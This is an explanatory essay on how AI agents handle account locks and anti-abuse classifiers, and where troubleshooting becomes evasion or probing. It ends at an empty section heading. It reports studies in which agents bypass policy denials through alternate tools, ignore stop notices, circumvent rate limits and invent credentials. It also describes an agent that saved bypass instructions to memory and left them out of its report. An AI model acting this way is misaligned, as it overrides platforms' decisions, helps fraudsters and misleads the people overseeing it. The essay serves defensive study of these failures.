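# Where legitimate troubleshooting ends and evasion of anti-abuse systems begins for AI agents

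## How platforms block accounts, and why legitimate users get caught

Online services that let strangers trade, post, pay or advertise attract fraud, spam and stolen accounts. Large platforms therefore run anti-abuse systems, which combine classifiers, fixed rules and human reviewers to find and stop misuse. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "allow" and "block". When it blocks a legitimate user by mistake, the error is called a false positive. Users blocked this way used to write to customer support or give up. Now they can also ask an AI agent to deal with the problem. An agent is a system that browses, fills in forms and takes other actions to carry out a task for a person or organisation, called its principal.

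An agent might respond to a block by troubleshooting, which means finding and fixing what went wrong, or by evasion, which means getting a result the platform has refused by keeping its anti-abuse system from recognising the case. The two can look much alike from outside, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how blocks happen.

### From signals to a block

In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail a system that their employer, Meta, has run on Facebook and Instagram. The system uses signals about an account, such as its age, how often it sends requests and what action the platform has taken against it before. Classifiers convert these signals into scores between 0 and 1, and the system makes a decision by comparing a score with a threshold.

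Payments work much the same way. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its model uses hundreds of risk factors to give each payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, elevated risk starts at 65 and high risk at 75, and Stripe blocks high-risk payments. A payment that scores 74 therefore goes through, perhaps with a human review, while one that scores 75 is blocked, even though the two customers may hardly differ.

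One company may compute the score and another act on it. Google's reCAPTCHA, a service that websites use to spot bots, returns a score from 0.0 (high risk) to 1.0 (low risk). Each site sets its own thresholds and chooses how to respond, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*. In an example from Google Cloud, a site presents a challenge to every visitor who scores below 0.5.

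A challenge is a test that a legitimate user should pass easily, such as a picture puzzle or a code sent by text message. Wilson and colleagues call this a "soft" action, because a user flagged by mistake loses a minute instead of an account. A representative Instagram rule from 2023 for suspected automation disabled accounts above a threshold and took no action against those below it. The new system chose from more actions, including warnings, puzzles, text-message codes and forced logins. In a two-week experiment, it cut scraping of user data on Instagram by 59%, with no significant harm on the two measures of user experience.

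How the system chooses matters for everything that follows. In the simplest version, it predicts two quantities for each account and each possible action: the abuse that would remain, and the legitimate activity that the action would stop. It then looks for the action with the smallest value of

abuse + *w* × cost,

where *w* is the number of spam posts the platform would let through to avoid blocking one genuine post. A platform could end all abuse by blocking everybody, as the engineers point out, so it has to settle on some *w*. A false positive is a mistake about the individual. In the aggregate it is a cost that the operator has budgeted for.

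### Why the rules move and the reasons stay hidden

Abusers, unlike most things a classifier sorts, adapt to avoid detection. In spring 2023, Meta's engineers added a warning notice to the responses Instagram's system could choose from, and the system picked it 13% of the time. A month later that share had fallen to 4%, since some abusers had learned to get past the notice. The engineers retrain the models daily for this reason, so a rule that locks a user out may no longer exist a few days later. Changes can also introduce bugs. One bug in a face-photo check left some account holders with no way to clear it, and the system took two days to stop choosing that check.

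Most firms keep their decision-making algorithms opaque and cite the risk that users will game them, according to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), a modelling paper. The online platform StackUp gives users suspected of cheating an outline of its process but no details of their case. In *How can I find out who I am suspected of cheating with*, StackUp cites the privacy of other users and "the integrity of our detection methods".

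Sometimes blocked users get no explanation simply because it goes to someone else. reCAPTCHA can attach reason codes to a score, including one for behaviour that matches an automated agent, but it sends them to the website, not the visitor. When Stripe blocks a payment as too risky, it sends the explanation to the business. There may also be no single reason to give when a score combines hundreds of factors.

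In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that firms overuse the claim that disclosure would help people game their systems. Disclosure has this effect only if people can easily alter the features a system measures and if altering them leads to wrong decisions. They find that this combination is rarer than firms suggest. In a later article, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) add that secrecy can also hide a decision-maker's own bias or carelessness, so nobody should take the gaming claim at face value. The 2020 modelling paper finds a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains from being open.

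Abuse detection is probably one of the harder cases for their view. Abusers are often organised, and the Instagram episode suggests they learn quickly even when the platform publishes nothing. That justifies keeping the exact triggers secret, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling a shopkeeper whether the problem is her address, her bank details or a customer's complaint. EU law now requires platforms to give reasons for many such decisions.

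### Why so many blocked users are innocent

An anti-abuse system can classify nearly every account correctly and still block more legitimate users than abusive ones. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 5,000 of them abusive, a system that catches 90% of the abusive accounts blocks 4,500 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 995,000, it blocks 4,975 legitimate accounts. Legitimate users then make up about 53% of the 9,475 accounts blocked.

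The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of accounts that are abusive to begin with. Legitimate accounts outnumber abusive ones here by 199 to 1, so a tiny error rate among them yields as many blocks as a high success rate among the abusers. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result a long way:

| Invented platform of 1,000,000 accounts | Abusive accounts caught | Legitimate accounts blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
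|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 abusive; catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 4,500 | 4,975 | 53% |
| Ten times as much abuse, same classifier | 45,000 | 4,750 | 10% |
| 5,000 abusive; higher threshold catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4,000 | 995 | 20% |

The last row leaves another 500 abusive accounts active, and these also harm legitimate users, so the trade-off is less favourable than it looks. Stripe similarly tells its customers that blocking more payments stops more honest ones, while blocking fewer lets more fraud through. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector of organised abuse with a similar trade-off. Raising its alert threshold from 10 to 40 increased precision (the share of flagged users who are abusive) from 91% to 93.7%, but reduced coverage from 99.7% to 89.9%.

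Platforms publish few figures on wrongly blocked accounts. Meta's closest figures cover posts and other content. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures describe the same errors, but the first is more useful to somebody whose post was removed, because it measures errors as a share of removals rather than of all posts. For accounts, the Instagram and Facebook experiments of Wilson and colleagues give a rough indication. They covered about 2.1 million accounts that had scored above a threshold set for 90% precision. If precision was close to 90%, about 200,000 of those accounts belonged to people who had not automated anything.

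Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions on content or accounts that users in the EU appealed through the platforms' internal channels, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). On the blogging platform Tumblr, 42% of EU users' appeals in the second half of 2025 succeeded.

Suspended accounts are harder to check. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms, received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content needed for a review in fewer than 150 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The centre overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can rule for the user by default, though its rulings do not bind platforms. A default ruling is also not evidence that the user was innocent.

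None of these percentages is a false-positive rate. People who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate up, while innocent people who give up are never counted. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that the company suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 and cut incorrect suspensions by 80%. Without the earlier number of incorrect suspensions, outsiders can't tell how many honest advertisers Google still suspends. Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* also mentions honest advertisers who broke a policy without meaning to, a group these figures leave out. Their suspensions are not classifier errors, though they must feel like errors to the advertisers.

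Bugs can also suddenly raise error rates. A bug in Discord's safety systems may have caused around 8,200 mistaken bans (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). At Meta, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a short period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The effect of a false positive depends a good deal on who the user is. In November 2026 Google disabled a developer's account while he was in the middle of an identity check. The company called it "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. In Prokerala's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026), the developer guessed that the cause was his activating a trial gift on an account that had been idle for some time. He regained access within a day, but millions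 of people had seen his post and he could directly contact someone at Google DeepMind, whereas most people in his position have only the appeal form, as Sharma (2026) observed in *A Google account ban just went viral*.

An appeal may not reach a person. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to contest a wrongful ban at Meta is often through more AI. *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon* (Foran, 2026) describes an Ontario woman who reached chatbots when she asked Amazon why it had banned her from ordering.

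### The locked seller and her agent

Suppose a woman who runs a small shop on a large online marketplace finds her account locked. The message mentions only "unusual activity". She has done nothing wrong that she knows of, although she moved house some months ago and never updated her address. She asks her AI agent to get the account back.

The case is invented but plausible. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* that Amazon blocked a British seller's whole account after two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints. Signals that count against a seller can come from someone else's attack on that seller.

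The agent has at least six things it could try:

- read the platform's help pages on locked accounts;
- wait, and retry the login once later;
- correct the outdated address;
- file an appeal through the platform's form;
- send varied attempts to learn what triggers the block;
- return under an identity that the platform will not connect with her.

People did all of these long before there were agents. One difference now is that a person who has to type everything herself gets tired and bored after a few attempts, which protects the platform a little, while an agent can work faster and keep going all night. Its persistence may also make matters worse, because the frequency of requests is one of the signals that Meta's engineers feed to their models.

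An agent can cause the block it is later asked to fix. In October 2026, Meta apologised for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that opposes President Trump, during nationwide protests. Meta said a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had set off its automated security system (Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026). Instagram's engineers traced the alarm to the accounts' "reading" activity (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*, 2026).

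A seller who tries something doubtful decides only for themselves, but the company that makes an agent and sets its rules in effect decides for every locked-out user who asks the agent for help. A habit that looks harmless in a single case may therefore reach a platform as thousands of similar attempts.

The agent often cannot check what its principal tells it. It may have only her word, her inbox and the two words in the lock message, while the platform holds the evidence that led to the block. Suppose all 9,475 blocked users of the invented platform ask the same agent for help, and each claims to have done nothing wrong. This is true of 4,975 of them. The other 4,500 can tell the same story just as well, and the agent will do for them whatever it is willing to do for the seller.

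## Telling a refusal from a malfunction

Before the seller's agent can choose among its six options, it has to work out whether it is facing a denial or a fault. A denial is a block that expresses a decision to refuse, while a fault is a failure that expresses no decision, such as a timeout or a storage error. Finding another route after a fault is legitimate. If the marketplace's app crashes whenever the seller saves her new address, for example, her agent can use the website instead. But if the marketplace has stopped her from selling until she proves who she is, an agent that gets her selling again some other way overrides the marketplace's decision.

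By this definition, a false positive is a denial rather than a fault, because the platform still decided to refuse the seller, even though its classifier was wrong. That may seem unfair to her, but an agent that treated mistaken refusals as malfunctions would have to rely on its principal to say which refusals were mistaken.

Even a real malfunction does not justify every workaround. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a report before uploading it and finds the scanner down. The agent could use another scanner or upload the report unscanned. Both options complete the task, but only the first keeps the protection in place.

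### What the agent has to go on

The words "suspended" and "not eligible" in a message express a decision, while "timed out" usually doesn't. "Unusual activity" suggests a decision without stating one, and "something went wrong" could mean almost anything. Platforms that want to hide what triggers a refusal have a reason to word it vaguely, so a vague message is poor evidence of a fault.

Web servers also attach a numeric code to each response. Code 503 means the service is unavailable, and 403 means the server refuses the request. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do next. The agent should repeat the request after a temporary failure, correct it when the error names a wrong value, and stop and tell the user after a permission denial. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. The seller's lock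 could belong almost anywhere in this scheme, since it may lift by itself, depend on her old address or be final. Repeating a request also has to be safe. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout does not prove the action failed. An agent that resends a payment after a timeout may therefore pay twice.

Some refusals look like faults. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under the kind of security restrictions that companies use, without telling the agents about them. Each restriction appeared to the agents only as an ordinary software failure, and they hardly ever gave up. Under the strictest rules, 2.7% of runs ended in an early stop, against 2.4% with no restrictions. Persistence was often right, because these figures cover tasks that could be solved within the rules, but there may be no such solution on a locked account.

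Another clue is whether the error repeats, since a fault often clears after a while and a denial tends to come back unchanged. But *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that bot-detection systems on large sites such as Amazon deny access only intermittently, so a refusal can also come and go. Checking for repetition also carries a risk that checking the other clues does not, because each new attempt may itself look suspicious.

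The agent can find out whether other users have the same problem by reading the platform's status page and public complaints. If thousands of people cannot log in, an outage is likely. If the rest of the site works and only her account is locked, a person or an automated system probably decided to lock it. But this clue can mislead. The bug in Discord's safety systems affected many people at once, and each of them still faced a ban.

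Some restrictions come with no message, as when a platform leaves a seller's listings up but stops showing them to buyers. Agents seem to handle these poorly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they missed 41% of the failures that had no error message, and sometimes their reports to the user obscured the inconsistency.

### The same failure, presented as a denial or a fault

In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to the reason for a failure when everything else stays the same. They wrote 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, access rights, code and customer records. In each, the agent's first action fails, and a second tool could produce the same result. The failure message gives a policy denial, a technical fault or no reason.

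Some runs also included a recovery hint, a sentence suggesting the second tool in case the first was unavailable. Developers write such hints to help agents work around broken tools. Across nine models and 23,056 runs, the researchers recorded how often the agent switched tools and got the result, which is a recovery if the first tool had a fault but a bypass if it had denied the request.

The table gives the switching rates for the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests. The other eight requests were improper in themselves, such as deleting one's own access log. In the last two columns, the failure message contains the hint.

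| Model | Denial | Fault | No reason | Denial with hint | Fault with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 38% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 66% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 50% | 49% | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15% | 65% | 74% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 53% | 55% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3% | 17% | 21% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 21% | 30% | 46% | 84% |
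| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 50% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 27% | 27% | 3% | 43% |

Without a hint, all nine models switched less often after a denial than after a fault, so they largely told the two apart. The "no reason" column is the most relevant to an opaque block, and every model's rate there was within nine points of its rate after a fault. Agents seem to assume a malfunction unless the message suggests otherwise, which is the wrong default for the seller's lock.

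Adding one hint beside the denial raised the bypass rates of seven models from 3–30% to 46–100%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash ignored the hint, but they also recovered from fewer faults than the others. Severity did little to prevent bypasses. In the 24 scenarios the researchers rated high-risk, such as disabling multi-factor authentication, the nine models bypassed 62% of denials with a hint and 20% of those without one.

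The same seven models bypassed 47–97% of denials when the hint came from an unrelated tool instead of the refusal. So although an agent might reasonably read a suggestion inside a refusal as permission from whoever refused, that probably isn't the main reason for the bypasses.

Lian and colleagues measure how well an agent separates the two cases by what they call discrimination:

discrimination = switching rate after a fault − switching rate after a denial.

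For GPT-6 Luna, this was 53 − 19 = 34 points without a hint and 94 − 75 = 19 points with one. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 9 points to −1 with the hint, so the stated reason no longer made any difference. The measure should be read alongside the bypass rate because it can rise even when bypasses increase. With the hint, GPT-5.6 Luna's discrimination rose from 17 points to 38 because its recoveries increased more than its bypasses, but it bypassed nearly half of the denials.

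All nine were low-cost models, some of them from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini) or 2025 (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano). Age does not explain the results, because GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026 and bypassed 75% of the denials that carried a hint. A more likely cause is that developers want agents to recover from failures, and some tests reward recovery indiscriminately. According to Lian and colleagues, *Bench2Robust* (2026), a test of how agents handle failing tools, counts switching to an equivalent tool after a persistent access error as correct.

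### What a denial covers

In a smaller experiment with real software, the user asked the agent to put a customer file in a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. Company policy forbade this, and the agent's host (the program that runs the agent and checks its actions) blocked the move. When the denial included a hint, GPT-4o-mini copied the file there instead in nine of ten runs, and reported success without mentioning the policy. Without the hint, it stopped every time. The two newer models received the denial in only nine runs between them and complied in all nine. In 21 other runs, they copied the file straight away, which didn't trigger the block because the rule covered only moving files.

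The company cared about where the customer data ended up and had no particular objection to the "move" command. Lian and colleagues therefore argue that a denial should cover the effect as well as the refused call. Under their rule, once the host has denied an effect, no later action in that session may produce it, whichever tool the agent uses.

They tested this idea on four of the models, in another 11,352 runs. With hints and no defence, the agents bypassed 63% of high-risk denials and recovered from 83% of faults. Removing the hints only from denials cut bypasses to 18%, with recovery at 82%. The remaining bypasses came from agents that found the other tool by themselves. When the host also recorded each denied effect and blocked every later attempt to produce it, bypasses fell to zero and recovery stayed at 82%.

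The zero follows from the design, because the host stopped the forbidden actions. This memory never blocked an action by mistake in 516 runs with faults, which is a more informative result.

Defences that relied on a model's judgement did worse. With a written rule against reaching a denied result by another route, the bypass rate was still 39%. Having a second model review every action reduced the rate to 7%, but it blocked so many legitimate detours that recovery fell to 9%.

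Outside a laboratory, the hard part is identifying which effect has been denied. Lian and colleagues gave the host a ready-made test for the effect in each scenario, whereas the seller's agent has only two words to go on. If the marketplace has denied use of the account until the address is right, correcting the address meets its terms. If it has denied this woman permission to sell there, returning under another identity produces the effect it denied.

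An appeal is fine on either reading, because it asks the marketplace to change its decision without bypassing anything in the meantime. She can also sell on a rival marketplace, since the first one decides only who trades on its own site.

### When a server asks an agent to leave

A server can also refuse automated access through a written notice, without technically blocking it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents valid credentials and the harmless task of checking a server's free disk space. When each agent connected, it received a notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect and report the notice to their operator.

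In 20 runs per model with the notice, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew in 15 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 registered the notice in only three runs and never withdrew. Without the notice, the five models finished the job in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice clearly caused the withdrawals.

A claim of permission could stop an agent from withdrawing. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o withdrew in all five runs when it had only the notice, but in just one of five when its instructions said the owner had authorized the check. Given the same claim, GPT-4o-mini still withdrew in all five runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also withdrew in both of its runs, reasoning that the server's own notice outweighed a second-hand claim.

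GPT-4o's choice is defensible if the claim is true, as Munirathinam suggests. The seller's agent has less of an excuse, because only the marketplace can authorize the seller's return, even though she can authorize the agent to act for her.

A lock may also arrive partway through a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs in which they received a halt notice mid-task. When the notice came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. They never acknowledged it when it appeared among the results of their commands, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with that placement.

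All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The wide spread between models is more likely to persist, and Lian and colleagues found a similar spread in newer models.

### Refusals by someone else's website

Both studies used explicit refusals. In one, the agent's own host issued the refusals and cited its policy, and in the other, a server displayed a plain notice. The seller faces an unexplained decision by a third party's fraud classifier, and no public study seems to have tested agents in that situation.

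Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest in *AgentHeal*. They asked agents built on 13 models for information from web pages behind paywalls, bot bans, human-verification tests, rate limits and other barriers. Their access policy prohibited certain ways of getting past these barriers, but they did not show it to the agents because they believed agents should respect a site's restrictions by default.

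The agents broke the policy in 11.0% of runs on an artificial web and in 17.7% of runs on recorded copies of real sites. On the real sites, rates ranged from 6.9% for Qwen 3.8 Flash Next to 42.1% for MiniMax 3.1 Flash. These averages may understate how often agents break the policy when a site refuses them, because some of the barriers were dead links and outages, which give agents fewer ways to break it. Agents rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could unlock the page. Showing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the policy lowered its violation rate only from 11.0% to 8.3%.

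Liu and colleagues do not treat every workaround as a violation. If a publisher's article is behind a paywall, an agent may read the free preprint and tell the user that it is a different version. The publisher has restricted only its own copy, not the findings, just as the marketplace can refuse the seller only on its own site.

Agents differ in the same way when they meet real bot protection. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), some declined to go further and others kept trying. But all of these barriers are visible, and none of them indicates suspicion of the agent's principal. An agent facing a silent account restriction would first have to recognise that it had been refused.

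### Three unclear messages

A server returns code 429, "too many requests", to enforce a rate limit. The refusal is deliberate but concerns only pace, so the server will accept the same request later. Researchers disagree on how to treat it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) handles it as a plain fault that the agent can fix by repeating the request at once. The access policy of Liu and colleagues requires the agent to wait for as long as the server specifies. Waiting fits a real platform better, because a rate limit has no purpose if nobody slows down.

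Agents often fail to respect such limits. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated harmless errors. When the error was a rate limit, agents running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, tried to get around it in 44 of 72 runs. Retrying once, as normal, after a passing network error did not count as circumvention. When Munirathinam's notice asked agents to slow down rather than leave, their behaviour did not measurably change, so polite requests may not help either. A developer who wants an agent to keep to a rate limit should probably build the waiting into the software that runs the agent.

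Suppose the seller's agent logs in and sees the message "Something went wrong." Whether the cause is a fault or a denial, it is reasonable for the agent to wait a little and try once more without changing anything. If the same message returns while the rest of the site works and nobody else reports trouble, the agent should treat it as a possible denial and ask the platform.

When an agent can't tell a fault from a denial, it is usually better to assume a denial. If that's wrong, the user is delayed, which can be expensive for a shop and worse if the only support is a chatbot. But if the agent mistakes a denial for a fault, it will work around the platform's decision, and it will do the same for any fraudster who gets that message.

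Many account locks are temporary denials, and an agent fully respects them by waiting until they expire. Munirathinam's notice format has a field for the expiry time, so the agent would know how long to wait if platforms used something like it. When the lock message gives no date, the agent can look up the usual length in the help pages or ask support, and then try the login once after that time.

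The agent also needs to remember the lock. The memory that Lian and colleagues tested lasts for one session, while a lock may last for days. If the seller opens a new session tomorrow and asks the agent to get her shop running, it may have no record of the refusal and start over.

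## When repeated attempts become probing

Each time the seller's agent tries to log in, the marketplace responds, even if only with the same lock message. An agent that changes something between attempts can compare the responses and work out what triggers the lock. Sending varied inputs to learn how a classifier sorts them is called probing, and researchers who study attacks on machine learning have tried to define it for about twenty years.

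### How researchers define an attack

The idea comes largely from work on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier labels each message malicious or innocent, and the adversary alters malicious messages to get them past it. Alterations can make a message less useful to the spammer, who won't change an email so much that it no longer sells anything.

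This game has no player like the seller, who is innocent, wrongly blocked and able to change her own input. The adversary may alter only malicious messages, and its payoff from innocent ones is zero, however the classifier labels them. A false positive reduces only the classifier's payoff.

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the adversary knows exactly how the classifier works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and let the adversary learn by experiment instead. Their adversary starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows. It can then submit others to see how the classifier labels them, and each submission is a query. The task is to find, with a reasonable number of queries,

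the input *x* with the smallest *a*(*x*) among all inputs for which *c*(*x*) = 0,

where *c*(*x*) is the classifier's label (1 for malicious, 0 for not) and *a*(*x*) is the cost to the adversary of using that input. The adversary does not have to understand the whole classifier. It needs only one cheap input that gets through.

This definition does cover the seller, because it relies on the classifier's labels whether or not they are correct. It also ignores whether an input is true, so a corrected address and an invented one count the same if they cost her the same. Her agent counts as an adversary as soon as it starts looking for an input that passes.

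*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to disrupt a service for others, force a system into the predictions the attacker wants, or extract confidential information. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. One capability is query access, the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions. The number of queries matters because a black-box attacker has to learn through them.

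Every customer of the marketplace has a black-box attacker's knowledge and, through the login page, something close to query access. Only the goal separates a customer from an attacker. The taxonomy covers only people already assumed to have an attacker's goal, so it can't be used to tell whether someone is an attacker.

NIST's definition of evasion doesn't settle the seller's case either. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a deployed model so that the model misclassifies it. Suppose the seller is honest and her agent gets the account unlocked by entering false details. "Allow" was the right answer for her, so on a strict reading the model misclassified nothing and there was no evasion. But Vassilev and colleagues also describe evasion as changing an input's class to one the attacker chooses, and entering false details to get an "allow" fits that description. The agent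 can't rely on the strict reading anyway, because it would have to know that the seller is honest.

The taxonomy also counts extracting a model's architecture or parameters as an attack, even if the attacker never evades anything. A shopkeeper who wants to know which of her details is wrong is asking for far less, but an agent that sends a long series of queries to find out may learn more than she needs.

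### Four possible marks of probing

Because the definitions assume a bad aim, an agent needs another way to recognise probing in its own conduct. Four signs seem worth considering: the number of attempts, systematic variation between them, inputs the agent knows are false, and keeping the results for reuse.

The number of attempts is the easiest sign of probing to measure and probably the least useful. *SCOPE* (2025) reports more than 180 cases in which an agent used up its retries on a site that had blocked it. The agent often only refreshed the page or clicked the verification button again, which is a nuisance for the site but reveals very little about how the site decides what to block. Some services also routinely send several requests. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), the service that xAI's search agent uses to read web pages sends a median of six requests per question.

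A small number of attempts also proves little. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) lists probing among the attacks on learning systems and notes that even a reply as bare as "Request denied" gives an attacker useful information. An attacker who already knows what kind of algorithm is in use may need only a few well-chosen probes.

The point at which the attempts stop is more informative. In one run from *ClawBench* (2026), an agent looking for a flat on the property site Zillow correctly concluded that it had met bot protection. Fourteen turns later, it noted that the check existed to block automated visitors and tried unsuccessfully to get past it anyway. Its early attempts could pass for troubleshooting, but by then it already knew what was blocking it and why.

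Systematic variation is closer to what people mean by probing, but harmless inputs can also vary in a regular way. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) give the example of security camera stills, which are so alike that a detector may mistake them for an attack. They argue that an attacker's queries differ from harmless inputs because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

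In honest troubleshooting, each attempt also often depends on the result of the last. If an address form rejects "Flat 2, 14 Mill Lane", the agent may put the flat number on a second line, and if that fails, drop the comma. Every attempt gives the same true address, and the form is only checking the format.

Varied retries can also become excessive and lead to a real refusal when the original problem was a fault. In a trial run by Jha and colleagues, an agent received a "not found" error for a file that did not exist. It wrote a program to try variants of the web address and turned to search engines, which temporarily blocked it.

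False inputs are a warning sign, though often of something other than probing. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* describes a blocked agent that made up credentials to create an account, trying to reach the protected site. This was deceptive, but the agent did not appear to be testing how the system makes decisions. False inputs can also be innocent, as when a programmer enters a payment company's dummy card number in its test environment, as the company intends.

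Probing doesn't require false information, either. Suppose the seller has two phone numbers, two bank accounts, and both a home and a stockroom address. Her agent would be probing if it submitted all eight combinations of these real details to see which ones the marketplace accepts.

The last sign of probing is that the agent saves what it learned. In another run by Jha and colleagues, Claude Code hit a network block, stopped, and recorded what it had found in the project's memory. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then restarted it. It got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in the same memory, where later agents could find them. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

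The first note was the kind of record any help desk keeps, so storing results can't itself be the problem. The second note contained instructions for later agents on how to bypass the block. The agent would still have bypassed the block even if it had forgotten everything at the end of the session.

### Three ways for the seller's agent to try again

The four marks don't always agree about the seller's agent:

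| | One retry, nothing changed | One retry after correcting the address | Planned series of variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One | One | As many as it takes |
| Variation | None | One change, made because the old address was wrong | Many, chosen in the light of earlier answers |
| Untrue inputs | The outdated address stays on file | The agent removes one | Possibly none |
| What the agent could record | Whether the lock had lifted | That the address was out of date | Which details get past the lock |

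The unchanged retry is the most innocent of the three, although it looks worst when judged by truthfulness. The planned series, which is the only clear case of probing, might pass a truthfulness test.

No single mark is as good a test as whether the agent would have a reason to send the input even if it learned nothing from the answer. The plain retry passes because the lock may have lifted. The retry with the corrected address also passes, because the marketplace should have the right address whether or not the account opens. That retry is still a query in Lowd and Meek's sense, since the agent may learn whether the address mattered. An input in the planned series fails if the agent sends it only to see what happens.

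If the lock remains after the address is right, the agent can look for other mistakes, such as an expired bank card. An account contains only so many errors, so the agent will soon have none left to correct. It should then stop and ask the marketplace, because it could keep trying variations indefinitely. This rule does not settle which changes count as corrections and which count as gaming.

The marketplace can't apply this test, because a single changed attempt looks the same whatever the agent's reason for it. The developer is better able to, since an agent's plan often appears in its logs. The seller may know less than either. Jha and colleagues found that, across all their tests, agents left about half of their unsafe behaviours out of their final reports. The seller could therefore tell the marketplace in good faith that she had only updated her address, even though its records showed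 forty attempts.

### What probing costs other people

Suppose the seller is innocent and her agent finds a combination of details that unlocks the account. That combination reveals something about the classifier that is just as useful to a fraudster. Nearly half of the blocked users on the invented platform are abusive, and the same combination may well get some of them through too. Vassilev and colleagues note that extracting a model is often only a step towards other attacks.

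The knowledge may also carry over to other sites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect other firms' websites, serve 49% of the sites studied but account for 75% of the denials. I infer from this that a weakness found at one site may exist at others that rely on the same company's detection. The study doesn't establish this, because it counted refusals of AI visitors rather than account locks, and the sites make some of the choices themselves.

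Platforms also learn from the attempts they receive. Barreno and colleagues use the term online learner for a system that keeps training on new inputs, which lets it adapt but also lets an adversary influence it. Vassilev and colleagues give real examples, including attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. The seller's agent has no such intention, but its made-up variations could still enter the training data. The platform may then become more likely to flag honest people who have recently moved house if it labels the variations as abuse, or easier to fool if it labels them as legitimate.

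One agent's attempts would hardly affect a model trained on millions of accounts. The concern is many copies of the agent doing the same thing. If the invented platform's 9,475 blocked users all use the agent and each copy makes three varied attempts, the platform receives 28,425 queries. No single copy's behavior looks excessive, but together their attempts could reveal much of what the classifier accepts.

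For that to happen, the copies need a way to share what they learn. A shared memory would be enough, like the one where Claude Code saved its instructions. Training could have the same effect without anyone writing the knowledge down. If a developer rewards runs that end with an unlocked account, later versions of the agent may favour whatever variations worked. People already swap tips on forums, but they have to notice what worked and post it, and others have to find it.

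Frequent retraining, like Meta's, limits this harm because what one agent learns slowly may be out of date before anyone can use it. It protects less against thousands of copies of that agent, which could gather the same information in an hour.

A developer can deal with this without banning shared memory. Every copy can benefit from knowing that the marketplace locks accounts with outdated addresses, if the help pages say so, or that locks usually last two days. The marketplace would presumably want users to know this. But the developer should exclude from memory and training any record of which inputs happened to get past a block.

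### The comparison with debugging

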